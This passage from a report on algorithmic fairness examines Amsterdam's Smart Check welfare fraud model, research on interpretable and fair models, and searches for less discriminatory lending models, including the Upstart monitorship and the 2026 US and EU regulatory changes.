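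A standard way to set such weights makes group and outcome unrelated in the training data. Suppose each group has 100 applications, and 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western ones need investigation. Giving the 40 a weight of 1.25 each and the 60 a weight of 0.83 each makes both sets count as about 50. Swapping the two weights balances the remaining applications. This method doesn't require working out which of the 15 curves caused the disparity.

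On the test data, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and about the same share of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

However, Lighthouse Reports found that the groups now differed much more in the share of flags that were wrong. It overstates the case when it describes this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility results rule out satisfying all the criteria at once when base rates differ, but they don't mean that narrowing one gap must widen another. In the first version, for example, flagging fewer honest non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the gaps in the table's first three rows.

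The reweighting also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than others. The city had not tested for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that equal treatment by migration background could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in the spring and summer of 2023. Enforcement staff checked each flagged application before starting a full investigation, and other employees made the final decisions about benefits.

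The model flagged more people than the city had intended. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, though this comparison is uncertain because the accounts conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

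The excess of flags is the easier failure to explain. More than half of the training examples were cases worth investigating, so the model's probabilities were probably too high for ordinary applicants. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the reweighted model had looked fair on the earlier applications and the city had made no correction for gender. The change therefore probably came from differences between the two sets of applicants, from the way staff judged them, or from chance.

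With so few applications, the difference could well be due to chance. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the true rates were equal, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

Project manager Paul de Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to test and improve it. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final end of the project to autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm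 Deloitte.

When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this decision also had biased results. The public register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

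### What readability contributed

Because the model used a short list of features, the Participation Council could make specific objections. Reporters could build a hypothetical applicant and see how each feature changed the score. An official could give a flagged applicant the actual reasons for the score, although those reasons would not show whether the underlying label was right.

The additive formula could also have helped developers find the source of a disparity. The difference between two groups' average totals is the sum of the differences in each feature's average contribution, just as SHAP values divided the gap in the lending example with two proxies. But developers need to know people's nationalities to calculate these differences. Equal average totals also don't ensure equal rates of wrongful flags, for the same reason they didn't ensure equal acceptance rates with support vector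 machines.

The first version's bias, the harm to parents and the reversal in the pilot all occurred even though the model was readable. Reporters uncovered these patterns because the city cooperated. European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics. The arrangement required trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

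Rotterdam's fraud model shows how much reporters can learn about an opaque model with access to it. Lighthouse Reports examined it with WIRED magazine in 2023 and described the tests in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The model was a gradient-boosted ensemble of 500 trees with 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. The reporters copied the training data, set one characteristic to the same value for everyone, and compared the resulting scores with those from another copy. Setting all the language features to poor Dutch made people about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as setting them to good Dutch. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. Rotterdam changed the features four times, failed to remove the bias and suspended the model in 2021. The reporters couldn't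 compare wrongful flags between groups, as they later did in Amsterdam, because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of past investigations.

### Can simplicity itself create inequity?

Amsterdam's experience shows that a readable model can be unfair, but not that its readability caused the unfairness. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan prove a stronger claim, that for every simple model of a certain kind, there is a more complex one that selects better candidates and more people from a disadvantaged group.

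The proof applies when a limited number of places go to the people with the highest scores. It assumes that a person's true chance of success depends on their features, not their group, and that features associated with low chances are more common in the disadvantaged group. A model is simple if it lumps together people with different features and gives them all the average score, as a short decision tree does. The proof also assumes that certain exact ties do not occur.

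For example, suppose a training course has 20 places left for 120 applicants without a diploma. Those with work experience have a 50% chance of completing the course, and the others have a 10% chance:

| Group | With experience | Without experience | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| Disadvantaged | 20 | 60 | 20% |

A simple model that ignores experience gives all 120 people the same score. Filling the places at random would, on average, admit 13 people from the disadvantaged group and produce about five completions. Admitting the 20 experienced people from that group would produce ten completions, so both numbers would be higher.

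In the same example, a model that leaves out experience can predict better by using group membership, because the advantaged group has a higher average chance of success. Using group membership works against everyone in the disadvantaged group, including those with experience. It no longer improves the predictions once the model includes experience.

The theorem shows that a better complex model exists, but not that any particular complex model is better. In the example, the improved rule uses group membership, which the law may forbid. Choosing at random among all experienced applicants would also produce ten completions, but admit only ten people from the disadvantaged group, fewer than the simple model does.

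Rudin can accept the theorem and still prefer readable models, because the theorem doesn't say how large the improvement must be. It also compares a simple model with true chances of success, which a city doesn't know when it trains on caseworkers' disputed judgements. The result applies most directly to Amsterdam's decision to use only 15 features, since leaving out a feature groups together people who differ on it. Adding curves together simplifies the model in a different way and doesn't necessarily give people who differ on a feature the same score.

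### Readable trees with a fairness condition

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, tried to make the assignment of unemployed people in Switzerland to training and job programmes both readable and fair. They used a policy tree, a decision tree that assigns each person to a programme to raise average employment. If women benefited more from vocational training and men from computer courses, a tree built only to raise employment would separate the sexes completely. The researchers wanted assignments to be statistically independent of the protected attributes, a version of demographic parity.

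They first transform the features to remove their dependence on protected attributes, then fit the tree. Since people may not understand the transformed features, a final step translates the tree's thresholds back into terms of the original features.

Suppose the transformation replaces earnings with a person's rank among people of the same sex. A rule that sends everyone below the 40th percentile to a course might then apply to women earning less than 45,000 francs and men earning less than 60,000. The translated tree would openly show different thresholds for women and men, the kind of treatment that Lipton and colleagues defend and others reject.

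On Swiss administrative records, the fairness condition reduced average employment chances only slightly compared with a readable tree without it. The people who did better or worse were mainly those with weaker ties to the labour market. The reduction is estimated from past records, and Smart Check had also looked fair on past applications before its pilot.

### Who gets the readable decision

If a fully readable model is not accurate enough, a developer can use a hybrid interpretable model, which applies simple rules to some people and an opaque model to everyone else. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a model can give some groups readable decisions much more often than others.

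One example of the approach is a model trained on COMPAS data. Its rules cover people aged 30 or over with no more than three prior crimes, and people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest decides all other cases, so a defendant under 24 never gets a readable decision.

The researchers measure the coverage gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest group shares of readable decisions. If the rules cover 70% of one group and 40% of another, the gap is 30 percentage points. The measure resembles demographic parity, except that it compares how often each group gets a readable decision, whatever that decision is.

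They tested four training methods on COMPAS, Adult and employment data from the American Community Survey. For each method and dataset, they trained 10,010 models, using ten settings and 1,001 versions of the training data per setting. After removing duplicates, they kept models whose error was within 1% of that of a reference model with similar coverage. Gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of people, and some approached 100 points. On COMPAS, one method generally gave African-American defendants readable decisions less often than other groups.

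Two of the methods search systematically for the best list of rules, so the researchers could make them reject any list with a coverage gap above 5 points on the training data. This limit greatly reduced the gaps on test data, with little change in accuracy or the number of rules. The limit often made the decisions fairer too. In one COMPAS test comparing men and women, where the rules covered most people, tightening it from 25 points to 5 reduced the average equal opportunity gap from about 25 points to 18.

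The constraint did little to make individual treatment more consistent. Similarly accurate models differed on whether the same person got a readable or an opaque decision about as often with the constraint as without it.

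## Consumer lending: choosing among equally accurate models

A lender can narrow the gap between groups by training many models and choosing a fairer one that is nearly as accurate as the best. This requires no constraint inside the learning algorithm, and the chosen model does not need an applicant's group as an input. The most detailed public account of such a search is about the American lending platform Upstart. An independent monitor found a fairer model but could not agree with the company on how much accuracy a lender must give up. Since July 2026, the main federal credit rule has no longer given lenders a reason to search for fairer models.

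### Same accuracy, different gaps

Suppose each of two groups has 50 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants. One model wrongly rejects 5 qualified people in group A and 15 in group B, while another wrongly rejects 10 in each group. Neither accepts anyone unqualified, so each makes 20 errors among 200 people and is 90% accurate. But the first model accepts 45 people in A and 35 in B, a gap of 10 percentage points, while the second accepts 40 in each.

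Which people a model gets wrong can depend on choices that hardly affect its accuracy, such as whether to include a particular feature, how deep to make the trees, or which random seed to use (the number that fixes the random choices made in training). A search tries many of these choices:

1. Set aside two samples of past applicants, one for choosing a model and one for a final check.
2. Train many candidates on the remaining data, each with a different set of features, different settings or a different seed.
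3. Measure every candidate's accuracy and gap on the first sample. Measuring a gap, here and in step 5, requires people's group membership, which lenders often have to estimate.
4. Discard any candidate that another one matches or beats on both measures. The rest form the frontier.
5. Decide how much accuracy to give up, choose the fairest model on the frontier within that limit, and measure it again on the second sample.

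For example, suppose the current model is 80% accurate with a gap of 12 points. A candidate with 79.5% accuracy and a gap of 9 points is not on the frontier if another has 79.7% accuracy and a gap of 8 points. A lender willing to lose one point of accuracy would choose the model with the 8-point gap, even if a 78% accurate model had a gap of 4 points.

Some lenders train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original's, according to a few people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Search methods varied greatly between companies, and one lender complained of having no "concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators.

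Choosing among ordinary models usually works less well than imposing a fairness constraint, because it can only find fair models that training happens to produce. In the account-opening fraud study, FairGBM was fairer and better at detecting fraud than a model chosen partly for its fairness from 100 versions of LightGBM.

### The luckiest candidate

Picking the best of many candidates on one sample exaggerates the improvement. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true gap of 10 points in acceptance rates between two groups, and the lender measures them on 1,000 applicants from each group. With acceptance rates near one half, each measured gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If these errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average about 3 points, even though that candidate's true gap is 10.

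Real candidate models agree about most applicants, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation were 0.75, the smallest measured gap would still be just over 6 points. On a new sample, the chosen model's gap would return to about 10 points. The search therefore needs a second sample, which the lender must not use to choose again.

A lender also has to decide when to stop searching for a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as a stopping problem, in which a developer retrains until there is good evidence that more searching would gain little. Suppose 300 random retrainings never produce a gap below 5 points. If more than 1% of retrainings could produce one, 300 failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The lender has then shown that this training procedure rarely yields a fairer model, but a different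 set of features might still yield one.

### Proving that no better model exists

Random search can find a fairer model but can't prove that none exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can do both for linear models. It minimizes the actual gap in error rates while enforcing hard limits on performance. The method uses mixed-integer programming, which can handle yes-or-no decisions directly, so it needs no smooth surrogate. The solver either returns a fairer model or certifies that no linear model meets the limits with a smaller gap. The certificate covers only the data and features supplied, and a boosted model might do better.

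*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this kind of search "vertical" and adds a "horizontal" search across different kinds of model. It uses mortgage lending as an example.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine what searches for less discriminatory models can establish. Once a lender knows who repaid, there is almost always a set of decisions that would have been fairer and more accurate. If a model accepted a white applicant who defaulted and rejected a Black applicant who would have repaid, swapping those two decisions improves both measures. But nobody could have known to make the swap beforehand. A useful definition of a less discriminatory algorithm therefore has to concern future applicants, whose outcomes are uncertain, and Laufer and colleagues conclude that it must include some standard of reasonableness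 as well as quantitative criteria.

Requiring a given accuracy also limits how far a search can narrow the gap between groups. In the example from the first section, 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B were qualified. Each error can narrow this 30-point gap by at most one point, so a model that is 90% accurate, with 20 errors, must have a gap of at least 10 points. Finding the fairest model at a given accuracy is computationally hard in general, but Laufer and colleagues show that this is a weak reason not to search, since simple methods often find improvements.

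*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether a better alternative exists. An alternative counts as better only if it is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these measures. The test starts from the assumption that no such alternative exists, so it may miss one that does if the sample is small.

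### Testing Upstart's model

Upstart's machine-learning model helps partner banks decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate, using information about education as well as credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that the company charged people more for having attended colleges that mainly served minority students. Upstart disputed this. That December the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

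Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had, as a group, the same average as other colleges. A college whose graduates earned 10% more than the average for these colleges counted as 10% above average overall.

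Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four reports, describes the tests in most detail. The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. For example, approving 43% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants gives a ratio of 0.86. A ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives if the difference was also statistically significant. For interest rates, the trigger was a difference of more than 0.30 standard deviations between the groups' averages. Only the approval ratio for Black applicants crossed either threshold.

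In a separate test, the monitor checked whether Upstart's variables acted as proxies for sex or age. It trained simple models to predict these traits from the variables and measured them by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most members of a group and mislabels few others. For sex, the score rose from 0.65 without the variables to 0.75 with them, which the monitor considered a small improvement. For whether a borrower was 62 or older, it rose from 0.06 to 0.56.

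The monitor then tested whether the variables that revealed age were useful only because they revealed it. It retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without those variables. Within one age group, a variable can't help by revealing which group someone is in. Removing the variables still affected performance, so they were not just proxies for age.

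This is a sensible test of individual variables, but as Relman Colfax acknowledges, it does not detect proxies that a model forms by combining variables. It also does not measure how much of the approval gap the variables cause. The model passed the proxy tests for race and still approved Black applicants at a noticeably lower rate.

### Models 2 and 4

The monitor searched for alternatives by retraining the model with many combinations of Upstart's variables and different training settings. An alternative was acceptable only if it did not create a new significant gap for another group, significantly worsen an existing one, or predict risk much less accurately for some groups than for others. It also had to be accurate enough, and this requirement became the main point of dispute.

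Upstart measured accuracy with a confidential error score that combined the risks of default and early repayment. The monitor estimated this score by cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other four. The average over the five parts had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart already accepted this much uncertainty when it adopted a model, so an alternative no more than 10 points worse should count as accurate enough.

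Two candidates stood out:

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved more, to at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 2 had the best approval ratio for Black applicants of any candidate within the 10-point limit. It also identified defaulters about as well as the existing model, which matters because lending to people who can't repay may harm them. Model 4 rejected fewer people who would repay but missed more who would default. Both models' improvements in approval ratios were statistically significant, but a significance test does not by itself correct for choosing two candidates from many.

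The profit estimates probably understate how profitable the alternatives would be. They treat the existing model's predictions as exactly right, so any different set of decisions tends to look like a mistake. But all three models overpredicted defaults in one check. Upstart's data also contained only loans that it had approved and borrowers had accepted, so nobody could see how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

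Another experiment tested whether small differences in accuracy persist on later loans. The monitor trained an ordinary model and a fairer one on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets. However, the monitor had chosen which variables to remove using data up to 2021, including the test loans, which weakens this evidence.

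Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended using the same method on future versions.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, but not the accuracy standard. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records the impasse. Upstart compared the existing and alternative models on the same data and measured the uncertainty in the difference between them. The monitor measured the uncertainty in the existing model's score and checked whether the alternative's score fell within that range.

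The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts of the data are 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on every part. The existing model's average error is 120, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 125 passes the monitor's test even though it did worse on every part. The errors vary mainly because some parts of the data are harder to predict, which affects both models equally.

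Upstart therefore had the better method for deciding whether an alternative is less accurate. The monitor's range also depends on how much data a lender has. With four times as many loans, the standard error in the example would drop to about 3.5, and the same alternative would fail, even though its loss of accuracy would matter no more than before.

But a consistent loss can still be too small to matter, and on this point the monitor had the stronger argument. Developers train the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will often do slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax warned that if the law never required lenders to accept any loss, they would rarely adopt an alternative, and testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart usually replaced a model only if the new one improved the error score by at least one point, so it already treated some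 differences as too small to act on. Model 2's loss, however, was almost five times that threshold.

Statistics alone can't determine how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. Some lenders tolerate a 5% fall in a standard measure of accuracy before they rebuild a model, and apply the same limit to fairer alternatives. In response, Upstart said that the company depends on outside investors who are unusually sensitive to accuracy. Officials have not settled the question either. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) notes that the US housing department refused to require "equally effective" alternatives, while banking agencies have worded the standard for credit in several different ways. In two cases about car loans, the federal consumer bureau proposed alternatives that would have cost lenders some interest revenue.

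Upstart also told the monitor that it had developed a better search method, adversarial debiasing, which reduces disparities using feedback from a second model that detects them. The company planned to use it mainly when the approval ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check how well the method worked.

### Unequal treatment and unequal impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than another without adequate justification. In credit, a disparate impact case traditionally had three steps: showing the unequal effect, showing that the practice served a legitimate business need, and asking whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. The last step gave lenders a legal reason to search for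 less discriminatory models.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then rewrote Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the act prohibits disparate treatment but does not authorize disparate impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

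The bureau bases its argument on the act's wording. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act partly because that law forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase about effects. The credit act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, and the bureau found no similar phrase in it. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The bureau acknowledges that two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the credit act, but considers their reasoning thin. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows such claims.

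The plaintiffs challenging the rule in court include BLDS, a consulting firm that worked on the Upstart monitorship (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case and that written arguments continue until 12 January 2027, so the rule remains in force in December 2026.

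Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that disparate impact claims survive the rule for home loans under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws. The rule matters most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans, the kind of lending Upstart specialized in.

The ban on disparate treatment still obstructs any method that uses race or sex to decide on an individual application. Such methods include separate thresholds for each group and small decision trees that correct scores differently by group. The ban also covers close proxies, variables that are useful solely or largely because they reveal a protected attribute. Age is a partial exception, since lenders may consider it in some ways that don't disadvantage older applicants.

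Searching among models and adding a constraint during training fit this ban better, because both can produce a single decision rule that ignores group membership. But the new federal credit rule makes even these methods less attractive for personal loans. It removes a federal reason to use them, and the bureau justified it partly by the concern that lenders were considering protected attributes when designing their policies. Choosing a model for its smaller racial gap comes close to this, so a cautious lender might now see some legal risk in searching. The safest course under the federal rule may be to delete the protected attribute and check for close proxies, but that would leave any gap caused by many weak proxies.

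The rule also narrows the exception for special purpose credit programmes, which had let lenders openly reserve loans for people of a particular race or sex who would otherwise have struggled to get them. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex in these programmes. During the monitorship, Upstart had proposed a programme offering lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

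### Reasons for a refusal

The 2026 changes left in place the duty to explain refusals. Under the CFPB's Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*), a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Citing internal standards or a failing score is not enough. The reasons must describe factors the lender used, and the official commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

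One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who narrowly passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income, 35 for debts and 10 for length of credit history, while people who narrowly passed averaged 25, 36 and 30. The main reason for refusal is then a short credit history.

This works exactly for an additive model like Amsterdam's, because its score is a sum of contributions. An opaque model needs an attribution method, and different versions of the Shapley value can assign different contributions to the same inputs, so two lenders with identical models might give an applicant different reasons. The duty is even harder to reconcile with the random mixtures that exponentiated gradient produces. If a lender chooses at random between a model that would approve the loan and one that would refuse it, a refusal is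 due partly to that random choice and only partly to the applicant's credit history.

An accurate reason for a lending decision can help an applicant correct an error or improve a later application, but an explanation of a single decision reveals little about gaps between groups.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

European lenders may be unable to measure the gap they want to close, because EU data protection law generally forbids organizations to process "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act created an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk.

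An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and models, and applies to organizations that use them as well as those that supply them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider of a high-risk system may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymized data would be inadequate. The provider must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

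The same law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Lenders are therefore allowed to use sensitive data to counter bias more than a year before the act's bias-checking duties apply to them.

Article 4a suits methods that need group membership only while a developer is building or testing a model, such as searching among candidate models or constraining training. The developer can measure the gaps between groups, choose or adjust the model, and then delete the sensitive data. The article is poorly suited to setting separate thresholds by ethnicity, because the lender would have to collect every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model. Lenders can measure gaps by sex or age without this exception, because neither is a special category of data, but ordinary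 data protection rules still apply.
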